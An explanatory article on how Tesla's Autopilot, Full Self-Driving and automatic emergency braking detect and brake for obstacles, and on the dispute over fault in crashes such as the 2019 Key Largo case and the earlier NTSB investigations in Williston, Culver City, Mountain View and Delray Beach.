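# Tesla Autopilot Obstacle Tests and the Dispute over Automatic Emergency Braking

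## How emergency braking, lane keeping and Autopilot work together

Most new cars can brake by themselves when a crash is about to happen. Many can also hold a set speed and steer within a lane while the driver watches the road. These are separate systems with separate triggers, and both may be running at the same time. Tesla sells the best-known systems for steering and speed, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. When a Tesla using one of them hits a parked truck, a test dummy or a wall, people disagree about which system failed, and sometimes about whether anything failed.

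Much of the disagreement is over which system should stop a car on Autopilot when it meets an obstacle. Autopilot's cruise control can slow the car early and gently. If it does not, emergency braking may activate at the last moment. Tesla tells drivers to rely on neither and holds them responsible for braking at all times. People can therefore attribute the same crash to a failure of Autopilot, emergency braking or the driver, depending on what they think each was supposed to do.

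### What each system does

Forward collision warning sounds a chime and shows a visual alert when a collision ahead is likely, but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a list of standard names that the American motoring club AAA drew up with Consumer Reports and others, defines AEB as braking to avoid a collision or make it less severe. *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of Tesla's current owner's manual, gives a more limited description, in which the car brakes when a collision is "considered unavoidable" in order to slow the impact. If a car braked from 40 mph and hit a dummy at 15, the system would have worked as Tesla describes, though a buyer who expected the car to stop would call it a failure.

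The US safety standard for future cars is stricter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, adopted it in 2024 for cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. It requires AEB to prevent any contact with a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in track tests at up to 62 mph (Federal Register, 2024).

Adaptive cruise control, which Tesla calls Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, holds a set speed on an open road and slows to keep a chosen gap behind a vehicle ahead. The driver sets the gap in time rather than distance, so it grows with speed. The Tesla manual's chapter *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* describes the system as a comfort feature and "not a collision warning or avoidance system".

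Corrective lane keeping steers only when the car drifts, while lane centring steers all the time. If a driver lets go of the wheel on a gentle bend, lane centring keeps the car following the bend, whereas lane keeping lets it run toward the line before nudging it back. Tesla's corrective features are Lane Departure Avoidance and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, and its lane centring feature is Autosteer. None of these features will steer the car around an obstacle in its own lane. Tesla's *Lane Assist* describes the corrective steering as minimal, and the design keeps the car within its lane.

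NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened an inquiry into an Autopilot recall, defines Autopilot as Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer working at the same time. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), does more. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it works on city streets, makes turns, stops at traffic lights and changes lanes on its own. It can also steer around a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. It still requires an attentive driver, and a cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention.

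For nearly seven years, every new Tesla came with Autosteer and cruise control, the two parts of Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). On January 22, 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new cars in the United States and Canada and moved it into the $99-a-month FSD subscription, CBT News reported. Cruise control remained standard. NHTSA's recall inquiry covers an estimated two million cars that already had Autopilot. In Europe, FSD has been called Tesla Assisted Driving since October 2026, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

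Emergency braking is separate from all these packages. In InsideEVs' *'The Car Stopped Itself'*, a Model Y owner describes how her car braked for another that had run a red light; the feature comes with every new Tesla. The lane-departure features Tesla added in May 2019 work when Autopilot is off, according to CTV News' *Tesla launches two new vehicle safety features* (2019). If Tesla locks a driver out of Autosteer and FSD for inattention, the safety features and cruise control remain available. The speeds below come from current editions of the manual, which vary a little by model and country.

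| System | Tesla's name for it | With Autopilot off | Speed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Forward Collision Warning | Works, unless the driver turns it off | 3–124 mph |
| Emergency braking | Automatic Emergency Braking | Works; comes on at every start | 3–124 mph |
| Corrective lane keeping | Lane Departure Avoidance | Works, if the driver selects "Assist" | 40–90 mph |
| Emergency lane keeping | Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance | Works, unless the driver turns it off | 30–90 mph |
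| Adaptive cruise control | Traffic-Aware Cruise Control | Works alone, when the driver engages it | 18–85 mph; lower behind another car |
| Lane centring | Autosteer | Does not work: Autosteer always brings cruise control with it | Up to 85 mph |
| Highway and city driving | FSD (Supervised) | Takes Autopilot's place | 0–85 mph |

### The driver's duty under partial automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that regulators and carmakers both cite, sorts these systems into six levels. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed continuously, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. Tesla has described Autopilot to NHTSA as Level 2. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes the driver's duty as "you drive, you monitor", and Tesla's FSD chapter says, "You are driving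 Model Y at all times."

SAE International's scale excludes emergency braking and corrective lane keeping because they intervene only momentarily. A car with excellent emergency braking and no other assistance is still at Level 0. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while engaged, and avoiding crashes is part of the automation's function. A Level 2 car may have separate crash-avoidance features, but the driver remains responsible for avoiding crashes. Tesla can therefore sell a system that steers for an hour at a time and still disclaim responsibility for stopping to avoid a crash.

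The levels describe roles, though, not behaviour. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The standard establishes who has the duty to watch the road, but only empirical research can show whether people can keep doing so for long stretches.

### From sensor to brake

An obstacle has to pass through several stages of software before it produces any braking.

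The first step is detection, which depends on the sensor. A camera records brightness and colour in a flat image, so software must estimate distances from an object's apparent size, position on the road and movement between frames. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the time the echo takes to return and closing speed from the shift in its frequency. It is less precise about direction. A radar that can only separate objects at least four degrees apart cannot distinguish objects less than about 7 metres apart at a range of 100 metres, roughly the width of two traffic lanes. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses sent in narrow beams, and thousands of these pulses build up a three-dimensional outline of whatever is ahead. Tesla used cameras and radar together until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility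 Conditions* (2026).

Older radar systems had particular trouble with stationary objects. When a car travels at 70 mph, a stopped truck ahead approaches it at 70 mph, and so do overhead signs, guard rails, bridges and drain covers. The radar's resolution was poor, especially vertically, so the software could not reliably distinguish a truck in the lane from a sign above it. Braking for every such echo would have made the car undriveable. Engineers therefore commonly programmed the software to discount stationary returns unless a camera confirmed them or the radar had earlier tracked the same object moving. This filter easily let through returns from slow traffic but might discard those from a fire engine parked across a lane.

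The software then classifies the detected thing as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian, a shadow or unknown. It tracks the object over successive moments, predicts its path and compares that with the car's own. It uses this to calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. If the estimated danger crosses a decision threshold, the car warns the driver or brakes.

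NHTSA asked Tesla about each of these stages in PE16-007, a 2016 inquiry into Autopilot and emergency braking. Its questions covered how the software recognizes and classifies objects, how long it tracks an object before treating the detection as reliable, and the order of warning, partial braking and full braking. Tesla answered, but the thresholds are redacted in the public copy. This makes it harder for outsiders to work out why a car crashed, because a video can look the same whether the car never detected a wall, mistook it for open road or reached its braking threshold half a second too late.

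### How early braking has to start

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing by v turns this into a time to collision, the latest one at which braking can still prevent contact with a stationary obstacle:

v / (2a)

On dry asphalt a good car can brake at about 0.9 g, or 8.8 metres per second squared. From 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) it stops in 18 metres, so braking must start at a time to collision of about 1.0 second. From 70 mph it stops in 55 metres, and braking must start at about 1.8 seconds. These are best-case figures, because brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force and a surface with half the grip doubles the time needed. If the obstacle is moving in the same direction as the car, only the difference in speed counts. A car at 70 mph that comes up behind one doing 40 can avoid a collision by braking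 at a time to collision of just under 0.8 seconds.

When braking starts too late to stop, the speed at impact is

v × √(1 − T/T₀)

where T is the time to collision when braking starts and T₀ is the v/(2a) just worked out. Take 40 mph and a start at 0.6 seconds. The car still hits at about 25 mph. (The 0.6 seconds assumes the original speed; because the car is slowing, contact actually comes after about 0.7.) The same 0.6 seconds at 70 mph leaves an impact at 57 mph. Late braking is far from useless, since in the 40 mph case it removes about 60% of the car's energy of motion. An older Tesla manual described a system built along these lines, which released the brakes once it had cut the speed from 90 to 40 kilometres per hour, as Tesla explained in its own example. That cut removes about 80% of the energy and still leaves a crash.

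Cruise control brakes more gently than AEB, so it has to start earlier. To stop at 0.2 g, a car travelling at 40 mph must begin braking about 80 metres from an obstacle, or 4.6 seconds before it would hit it at constant speed. At 70 mph, those figures rise to 250 metres and 8 seconds. Tesla says its collision warning reaches about 160 metres. If cruise control can use the same range, a car at 70 mph that recognises a stopped truck at that distance is five seconds from impact and can stop with a steady 0.31 g. Passengers would notice that braking, but it is much gentler than an emergency stop. If the car doesn't recognise the truck until it is 50 metres away, full braking cannot prevent the crash. So when a car on Autopilot hits something stationary at highway speed, it has usually missed its first chance to stop well before AEB becomes involved.

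Designers don't set AEB to trigger just a little before v/(2a), partly because the driver may be about to steer. Moving 2 metres sideways at a steady 0.5 g takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, whereas stopping takes longer the faster the car is going. At 40 mph the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve nearly coincide, but at 70 mph a driver can still swerve clear almost a second after it has become too late to stop. At that speed, a system that waited until a swerve was impossible would always start braking too late to avoid the crash. Tesla told NHTSA in the 2016 inquiry that it chose its braking interventions to minimise the risk of blocking the driver's evasive manoeuvre.

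### Missed obstacles and false activations

The other reason to wait before braking is that a pedestrian's position is easier to predict over a shorter time, although every tenth of a second of delay makes braking less effective. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within about 4 metres of their present spot in three seconds. They could have stepped from the pavement into the middle of a lane, or stopped at the kerb. Over one second, the range is only 1.4 metres.

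Any threshold therefore trades missed obstacles against false activations, which drivers call phantom braking, where the car brakes for a hazard that is not there. Because real emergencies are so rare, false activations can outnumber correct ones even when the software seldom makes mistakes. In a made-up example, a car passes 100 objects per mile (parked cars, signs, people on the pavement) and meets one true emergency in 100,000 miles, so it passes ten million harmless objects for each real hazard. If the software misreads only one harmless object in a million, the car brakes hard ten times without cause for every time it does so correctly. An unnecessary hard stop on a motorway can cause a crash from behind, and a driver who has experienced a few will want to turn the system off.

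Alongside its collision tests, the US standard includes two false activation tests, described in the Federal Register, in which the car must not brake hard for something harmless. Without these tests, a car that braked for everything could pass.

Designers can let cruise control act on weaker evidence and at longer range than AEB, because easing off for a shadow causes only a little delay and irritation. Like AEB, cruise control can still miss a real obstacle or react to a false one. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* warns that it may fail to detect objects, and that it may slow for vehicles that do not exist or are in another lane.

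Better sensors and software can reduce both missed obstacles and false braking, which makes comparisons between cars worthwhile. Changing the braking threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A car that stops for a dummy in a single test may have a better system or just a lower threshold, and telling which requires also counting how often it brakes for nothing.

### The manual's limits and the accelerator pedal

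Tesla says automatic emergency braking (AEB) covers frontal collisions and has limited function in reverse. Sharp curves, heavy rain, snow, fog, direct sunlight, oncoming headlights or a dirty camera can impair it. Tesla also warns that the car may brake wrongly or not at all when a vehicle is partly in its path or there is debris on the road. Drivers can switch AEB off only while parked, and only for the current drive. In 2016 Tesla told NHTSA that drivers got no notice when conditions such as weather temporarily disabled AEB. That gap seems to have closed, since according to the current manual a warning appears on the screen whenever AEB is unavailable.

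Tesla warns that at speeds above 50 mph, cruise control may not slow the car when a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a stationary one. The *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* chapter of the 2018 Model 3 manual, written when the cars had radar, has nearly the same warning. That the warning still applies to camera-only cars suggests that radar filtering was never the whole problem. A vehicle that changes lanes late also hides the obstacle from a camera and leaves little time for any sensor to detect it. For FSD, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* also lists debris and rare objects, such as ramps or cargo that stick out from vehicles.

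Warnings like these are poor evidence of how well a system performs. A manufacturer has every reason to word them broadly, and would use the same text whether the car missed one obstacle in ten or one in ten thousand. But they are good evidence of what Tesla promises, and the manual consistently makes the driver responsible for stopping the car.

AEB does not brake, or stops braking, if the driver turns the wheel sharply, presses and releases the brake pedal, or accelerates hard while the system is applying the brakes. The current manual does not define "hard", but an older Model 3 manual defined it as the accelerator pedal moving from below 90% to above 90%. As with swerving, a driver who floors the pedal may have a good reason, such as clearing a level crossing, so the designers chose to let the driver override the system.

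Under cruise control, a much lighter press of the accelerator is enough to stop the car from braking for obstacles. Pressing the pedal overrides the set speed, and in *Autopilot Features*, an older chapter, Tesla tells drivers who use it to exceed Autosteer's speed cap that the car "will not brake for detected obstacles" while they press it. After ten seconds, the car displays the message "Cruise control will not brake", according to Tessie's *APP_w356_driverOverriding*, a third-party listing of Tesla alerts. Pressing the brake pedal cancels Autopilot, but pressing the accelerator is not on the list of actions that do. Autosteer keeps steering and its blue icon stays lit, although the early layer of braking is off. Drivers can easily get into this state, since Tesla's FSD chapter suggests pressing the accelerator lightly when the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light.

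When automatic emergency braking activates, it also cancels cruise control, Autosteer and FSD. Autopilot can therefore be steering a second before a collision but be off at impact, and a record of only the moment of impact would not show that it had just been steering.

Read literally, the manual means that only hard acceleration cancels automatic emergency braking (AEB), so AEB remains available when the driver's foot rests lightly on the accelerator. But the wording covers a driver who accelerates after AEB has started braking. It doesn't specify what AEB will do if the driver was already holding down the accelerator when the obstacle came into range, as in the 2019 Florida crash behind the Benavides lawsuit.

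## Three views of what a driver-assistance test should measure

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone, reached for it and ran a stop sign at a T-junction. His Model S was going around 60 mph when it hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

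The lawsuit that followed revealed two opposing views of what such a car should do. Tesla and its defenders judge each system by the job Tesla gives it, and hold the driver responsible for everything else. Critics judge the car as a whole, including its effect on the driver. Organisations that rate cars for buyers take a third view and score the parts separately. Regulators face the same choice. EU countries may vote on December 15 on whether to approve FSD (Supervised), according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

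### Tesla's case: judge each system by its job

Tesla holds that the driver alone caused the Florida crash. In a statement to NPR, quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company blamed "a distracted driver" who was "pressing the accelerator, speeding and overriding the car's system". After a jury found Tesla partly liable, the company told the judge that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the outcome, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which Card Sound Road was not. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Tesla's argument that at Level 2 the driver nevertheless decides when to use the system, along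 with the plaintiffs' replies. On Tesla's reasoning, a test in which nobody brakes leaves out the driver, who is half of the safety system.

Tesla treats emergency braking as a last resort. Its manual says only that the feature softens an impact, but InsideEVs quotes Tesla's support pages as saying that it may "help avoid the impact entirely". Either way, a test that counts any contact as failure gives the system no credit for softening a crash.

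The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, asks an appeals court to overturn the verdict and extends the defence to carmakers in general. The plaintiffs had said that the 2019 Model S needed three more features: geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads; a camera that monitors the driver; and braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that the extra braking would cause more phantom braking. It also points out that nobody claimed an ordinary 2019 car needed these features. The plaintiffs wanted them because the Model S had Autopilot, so a carmaker could have reduced its legal risk by selling no driver assistance.

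That would be a bad outcome if Autopilot saves lives. The Chamber offers little support for that premise, citing only a general NHTSA page on the technology's potential. Tesla relies on crash figures from its whole fleet, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had had it. The reasoning is sound in principle. Suppose a feature prevents a hundred ordinary crashes for every five it causes by missing strange obstacles. It would fail a test made up only of strange obstacles, yet more people would die if it were withdrawn.

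Defenders also want tests to use the right feature and current software. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, filmed a Tesla on Autopilot driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* reported that users on X objected that he should have used FSD. Tesla's lawyers made a similar complaint about the Dawn Project, a campaign group that drives Teslas at child-sized dummies. According to Fortune (2022), they relied on a claim that FSD was "never engaged", because it needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. The group denied this in a sworn statement.

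Software versions are also a problem for professional testers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, published its first ratings of these systems in March 2024. Both Tesla systems had run software older than the December 2023 recall (IIHS, 2024).

### The critics' case: the car invites the inattention

Critics focus first on how automatic steering affects the driver. With Autosteer on, someone who reaches for a phone no longer drifts out of the lane, so nothing prompts them to look up. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawsuit alleged McGee relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop for objects in the car's way. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former senior adviser to NHTSA, gave evidence for the plaintiffs. She summed up his thinking as "My car's got it", although McGee never testified to that.

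Critics say that if a product makes inattention more likely, its designer has to plan for it. Cummings called Autopilot "defective" and said its driver monitoring was too weak to keep people attentive, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot 'defective' in Miami federal trial* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that she told jurors drivers had trouble accessing the manual's warnings, Tesla already had a problem with drivers ignoring alerts, and other carmakers were using geofencing. Asked why Tesla was not, she answered, "I believe they were using that as a way to sell more cars," according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

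Alan Moore, a forensic engineer and another of the plaintiffs' experts, based his argument on the car's log, which showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. Each lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he would often pull over and shift into Park and back into Drive. On average, he had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes. Moore argued that a one-week lockout would have either kept Autopilot off on the day of the crash or taught McGee to watch the road.

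Tesla replied that a longer lockout would have changed the timing of all later lockouts, so nobody can know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. This is a good objection to the first half of Moore's argument but does not affect the second, though Moore based that half partly on informal conversations with Tesla owners. Tesla has since adopted a week-long suspension, as the U.S. District Court observed.

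Moore argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee or braked when it detected obstacles, but he never firmly claimed that emergency braking should have activated. This is why critics object when people describe such a crash as a failure of "only" emergency braking. A car already steering and controlling its speed has less reason to wait until the last moment to respond.

Musk said in 2016 that braking "probably works better with Autopilot on than off", and the plaintiffs quoted his reasoning against Tesla. He explained that emergency braking normally has to wait in case the driver swerves, but with Autosteer on, the computer is steering and can brake early enough to stop. He also said it "doesn't matter what the object is", provided the radar detects something dense in the way.

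Musk's statement is close to the critics' own standard that a car steering itself toward something solid should stop. It is weaker evidence of what a Tesla can do now, because he was describing a radar system that the company later dropped. He also did not address the case where a driver is pressing the accelerator and the computer no longer has sole control of the speed.

Dan O'Dowd, founder of The Dawn Project, wants regulators to keep self-driving cars off the road until their makers prove that the cars will not run down children. He develops secure operating systems for customers that include military aircraft programmes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. After one demonstration, he said software that drives past stopped school buses "must be banned immediately", as Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests* reported.

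O'Dowd's group says its test track, with nothing on it but the car and the dummy, is "more favorable to FSD" than a street full of shadows, signs and parked cars, according to IFLScience. By this reasoning, a car that fails the easy case should not be trusted with harder ones. O'Dowd also supplies the car industry, as Fortune noted, so he may have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### The raters' case: score each part separately

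Euro NCAP, which tests new cars for European buyers, gives driver assistance two scores, described in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). Assistance Competence covers how clearly the maker explains the system's limits, how the car monitors the driver and shares control, and how well cruise control works. Safety Backup covers whether the car avoids other road users, how it responds to a blocked camera, and whether it stops safely when the driver becomes unresponsive.

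Euro NCAP reasons that automation creates risks for the people who supervise it, so a car has to keep its driver engaged and also provide a backup. A good backup does not make up for poor engagement. Suppose emergency braking prevents nine out of ten crashes in two cars, but one car's assistance makes its driver so inattentive that emergencies come up three times as often. That car will crash three times as often as the other.

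The overall grade is a weighted total, so a high score in one area can partly offset a low score in another. But a Model S that scored 94% for backup and 30% for assistance received only a "Moderate" grade.

Raters value shared steering for the same reason. Euro NCAP praised a Porsche for blending the driver's steering with its own, and marked the Tesla down because its steering resists the driver and then switches off. A driver who knows that steering around a pothole will cancel the assistance has a reason not to steer. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* makes the same argument.

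IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. Its ratings therefore cover safeguards rather than how well the system drives. To be rated "good", a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, stop the car if the driver ignores warnings, and stay off when emergency braking is off. Good marks in other categories do little to raise the overall rating of a system with weak monitoring. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 earned the top mark in four of seven categories but was still rated "poor" overall.

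IIHS reports that its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has found that features which warn or intervene in an emergency reduce insurance claims. That supports Tesla's claim that emergency braking is useful even when it is imperfect, but not its similar claim about Autopilot. Safeguard ratings describe a system's design, so the raters are in effect predicting that drivers will behave better, and only crash data could confirm that.

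### What all three accept

The three groups disagree about how far a carmaker must design for lapses in drivers' attention. None of them denies that the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road, and Moore agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. All three also expect drivers to fail at times. Tesla compared the crash to "so many unfortunate accidents since cell phones were invented", Moore accepted that drivers "get distracted using cell phones all the time", and IIHS built its ratings around wandering attention. They all value emergency braking too, and the critics complain that the car does too little of it.

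### The points in dispute

1. Which obstacles count? Euro NCAP tests with cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, which drivers meet every day. The Chamber says that buyers in 2019 would not have expected a car to brake for hazards outside its lane, and it puts the parked Tahoe in that group. Rober expected a car to stop for a painted wall.

2. What do track tests and staged demonstrations show? Both sides have objected to the other's tests as unrealistic. In the Florida case the plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude crash tests by Tesla's own expert, because the conditions differed from those of the real crash.

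3. Are cameras enough? Rober ran his tests with a second car that used lidar from the company Luminar, and another YouTuber alleged that Luminar was paying him. Cummings has called for a different remedy. She wants Tesla to fix its computer vision so that it detects obstacles better, according to George Mason University (2024).

4. Can drivers supervise? A psychologist testifying for Tesla said that no improvement to Autopilot would have changed McGee's behaviour, as Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Expert Says No Tech Would've Stopped Reckless Driver*, reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, has called for monitoring standards that "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation", according to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*.

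5. Who is at fault after an override? When a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and so overrode Autopilot, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. McGee never pressed his by more than 20%, and Autopilot went on steering. The two sides disagreed about whether his emergency braking was still active.

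6. What do crash figures prove? Tesla has published figures to show that its cars are far safer with Autopilot on than off. IIHS president David Harkey said of such systems in general that "there is no evidence that they make driving safer", in IIHS's announcement of its ratings programme. Much depends on whether Tesla compares similar drivers on similar roads.

7. Did the advertising mislead? The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the very name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead, Fortune (2025) reported, and Euro NCAP also considers the name misleading. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that it confused drivers. In a separate case over its "self-driving" claims, Tesla argues that buyers cannot sue as a group without proof that they all saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

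## Which obstacles should emergency braking stop for?

On May 7, 2016, a truck pulling a trailer crossed a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Model S on Autopilot. The day was clear and the road was dry. The Model S driver had raised his cruise setting to 74 mph less than two minutes earlier, and he did not brake or steer. The car did not warn him or brake either, and he died when it went under the trailer.

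NHTSA (2017) calculated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. A car at 74 mph covers about 230 metres in that time and can stop in about 62 metres on a dry road. If the Model S had started braking when the truck came into view, a steady deceleration of 0.24 g, which is ordinary firm braking, would have stopped it in time. NHTSA nonetheless closed its inquiry, PE16-007, in January 2017 without identifying a defect in either Autopilot or the emergency braking.

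### Why crossing traffic fell outside the design

NHTSA reasoned that carmakers had built the emergency braking of that period to prevent rear-end crashes, and that a truck crossing the road is a different problem. The 2015 Model S would brake only if both the camera and the radar identified a threat. The camera's chip, made by the supplier Mobileye, classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of their rear ends, which the side of a trailer did not match. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was crossing the car's path.

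Tesla was not behind its competitors in handling crossing traffic. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, and with cruise control on they usually slowed enough that emergency braking wasn't needed. Neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned in front of it.

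The industry had considered emergency braking for crossing traffic years earlier but did not pursue it. A research project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007 to 2011 tested emergency braking for crossing cars, turning cars, poles and trees. No combination of sensors responded reliably. The crossing target was in view only briefly, and the software recognised it "very late or not at all". The researchers also expected that any system sensitive enough to detect these impending crashes would brake unnecessarily more often.

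The difficulty of braking for crossing traffic depends on the other vehicle's speed and length. At 74 mph, emergency braking has to start about 1.9 seconds before impact to prevent contact. A car crossing at 30 mph is then still 25 metres off to the side. It may yet stop at the junction, and if it doesn't, it will occupy the lane for only about 0.6 seconds, so a timing error of a few tenths of a second can change a predicted collision into a predicted miss. A 21-metre truck crossing at 10 mph blocks the same lane for more than five seconds and is often already across the road when braking has to start. Software can then treat it almost as a stationary obstacle. This makes prediction much easier, and the main difficulty is recognising the side of the trailer as something solid.

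PE16-007 is good evidence that Tesla's braking was normal for 2016. It is much weaker evidence about what braking ought to do. The research project had validated only rear-end tests, NHTSA's consumer rating programme then adopted rear-end tests, carmakers designed for them, and NHTSA judged Tesla by what carmakers did. A shortcoming common to every manufacturer could not show up as a defect by that method. NHTSA itself wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. (The inquiry's much-quoted figure, a drop of almost 40% in crash rates after Autosteer arrived, concerns the fleet as a whole and says nothing about crossing trucks.)

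NHTSA recorded in a footnote that the Tesla system was meant to prevent rear-end crashes and, when cruise control was on, to avoid pedestrians and stationary objects in the car's path as well. By the time the inquiry closed, Tesla had sent out an update with a feature called In-Path Stationary Object braking.

### The NTSB's different question

The NTSB learned of the Williston crash through NHTSA's inquiry and opened its own, which focused on how the car driver had used Autopilot. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. In September 2017 it added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. It accepted that the car was not designed to recognise a crossing truck.

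The NTSB did not accept that this settled the matter. If a car cannot recognise crossing trucks, its maker can improve the emergency braking or keep Autosteer off roads that trucks cross. Tesla's manual said where Autosteer should be used, but drivers could switch it on anywhere, so the NTSB asked Tesla and other carmakers to build such limits into the software.

Restricting Autosteer to freeways would be a simple way to avoid the crossing problem, because freeways have no cross traffic. It would have prevented the Williston crash and one of the three later crashes that the NTSB investigated. The other two happened on freeways, where Autosteer was meant to be used.

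### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

Autopilot was steering in all four of these crashes.

| Crash | Obstacle | Speed at impact | Collision warning | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Trailer crossing the road | 74 mph | None | None |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Fire engine parked across a carpool lane | 31 mph | About half a second before impact | None |
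| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | None | None |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Trailer crossing the road | 69 mph | None | None |

In Culver City, a 2014 Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in slow traffic, with its cruise control set to 80 mph. Three or four seconds before the crash, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the fire engine. The Tesla treated the lane as clear and sped up. Nobody was hurt.

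NHTSA had called this kind of event a "cut-out" in PE16-007 and counted it among the situations that the assistance systems of the time could not handle. Volvo's manual, like Tesla's, warned about it. But avoiding the Culver City crash would not have required demanding performance. A car travelling at 31 mph can stop in about 11 metres, so braking 0.8 seconds before impact would have been enough. Even if full braking had begun only when the warning sounded, it would have cut the impact speed to roughly 19 mph. The car was moving at town speed towards a stationary fire engine that was in plain view for three seconds, and if a duty to brake covers anything beyond ordinary traffic, it should cover that.

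In the Mountain View crash, Autosteer mistakenly steered a 2017 Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the freeway and an exit ramp. With no vehicle ahead to follow, cruise control accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph in the last three seconds before impact. The driver died when the car hit a crash cushion, a metal structure that is supposed to crumple in front of a barrier but had already been crushed in an earlier crash.

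The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect a crash cushion like the one at Mountain View, and that NHTSA did not require it to. Designers have a good reason to leave barriers out, because every bend on a motorway briefly puts a barrier straight ahead of the car, and a system that braked for each one would be useless. But that reason depends on someone steering competently around the bend. At Mountain View, Tesla's software was choosing the path, so it had the information to determine that the path ended at the barrier. Three seconds before impact, at 62 mph, the car still had nearly twice the distance it needed to stop.

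The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. The driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before his Model 3 reached a truck crossing the highway, and he died when the car passed under the trailer. Tesla told the NTSB that the warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. It also said the camera system had not consistently tracked the truck as an object or a threat.

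By the time of the Delray Beach crash in 2019, Tesla had replaced Mobileye's chip with its own camera software, so the weakness seen at Williston was not limited to one supplier's image library. The two crashes were nearly three years apart, and both drivers died in much the same way. Carmakers can fairly say that no system in 2016 was built to brake for crossing trailers, but that argument is weaker for 2019, when the hazard was known, and it weakens further each year. Euro NCAP has scored cars on braking when they turn across oncoming traffic since 2020 and on braking for crossing cars since 2023. Those tests run at town speeds, so they do not prove that a car could have stopped at Delray Beach, but engineers no longer treat braking for a vehicle seen from the side as infeasible.

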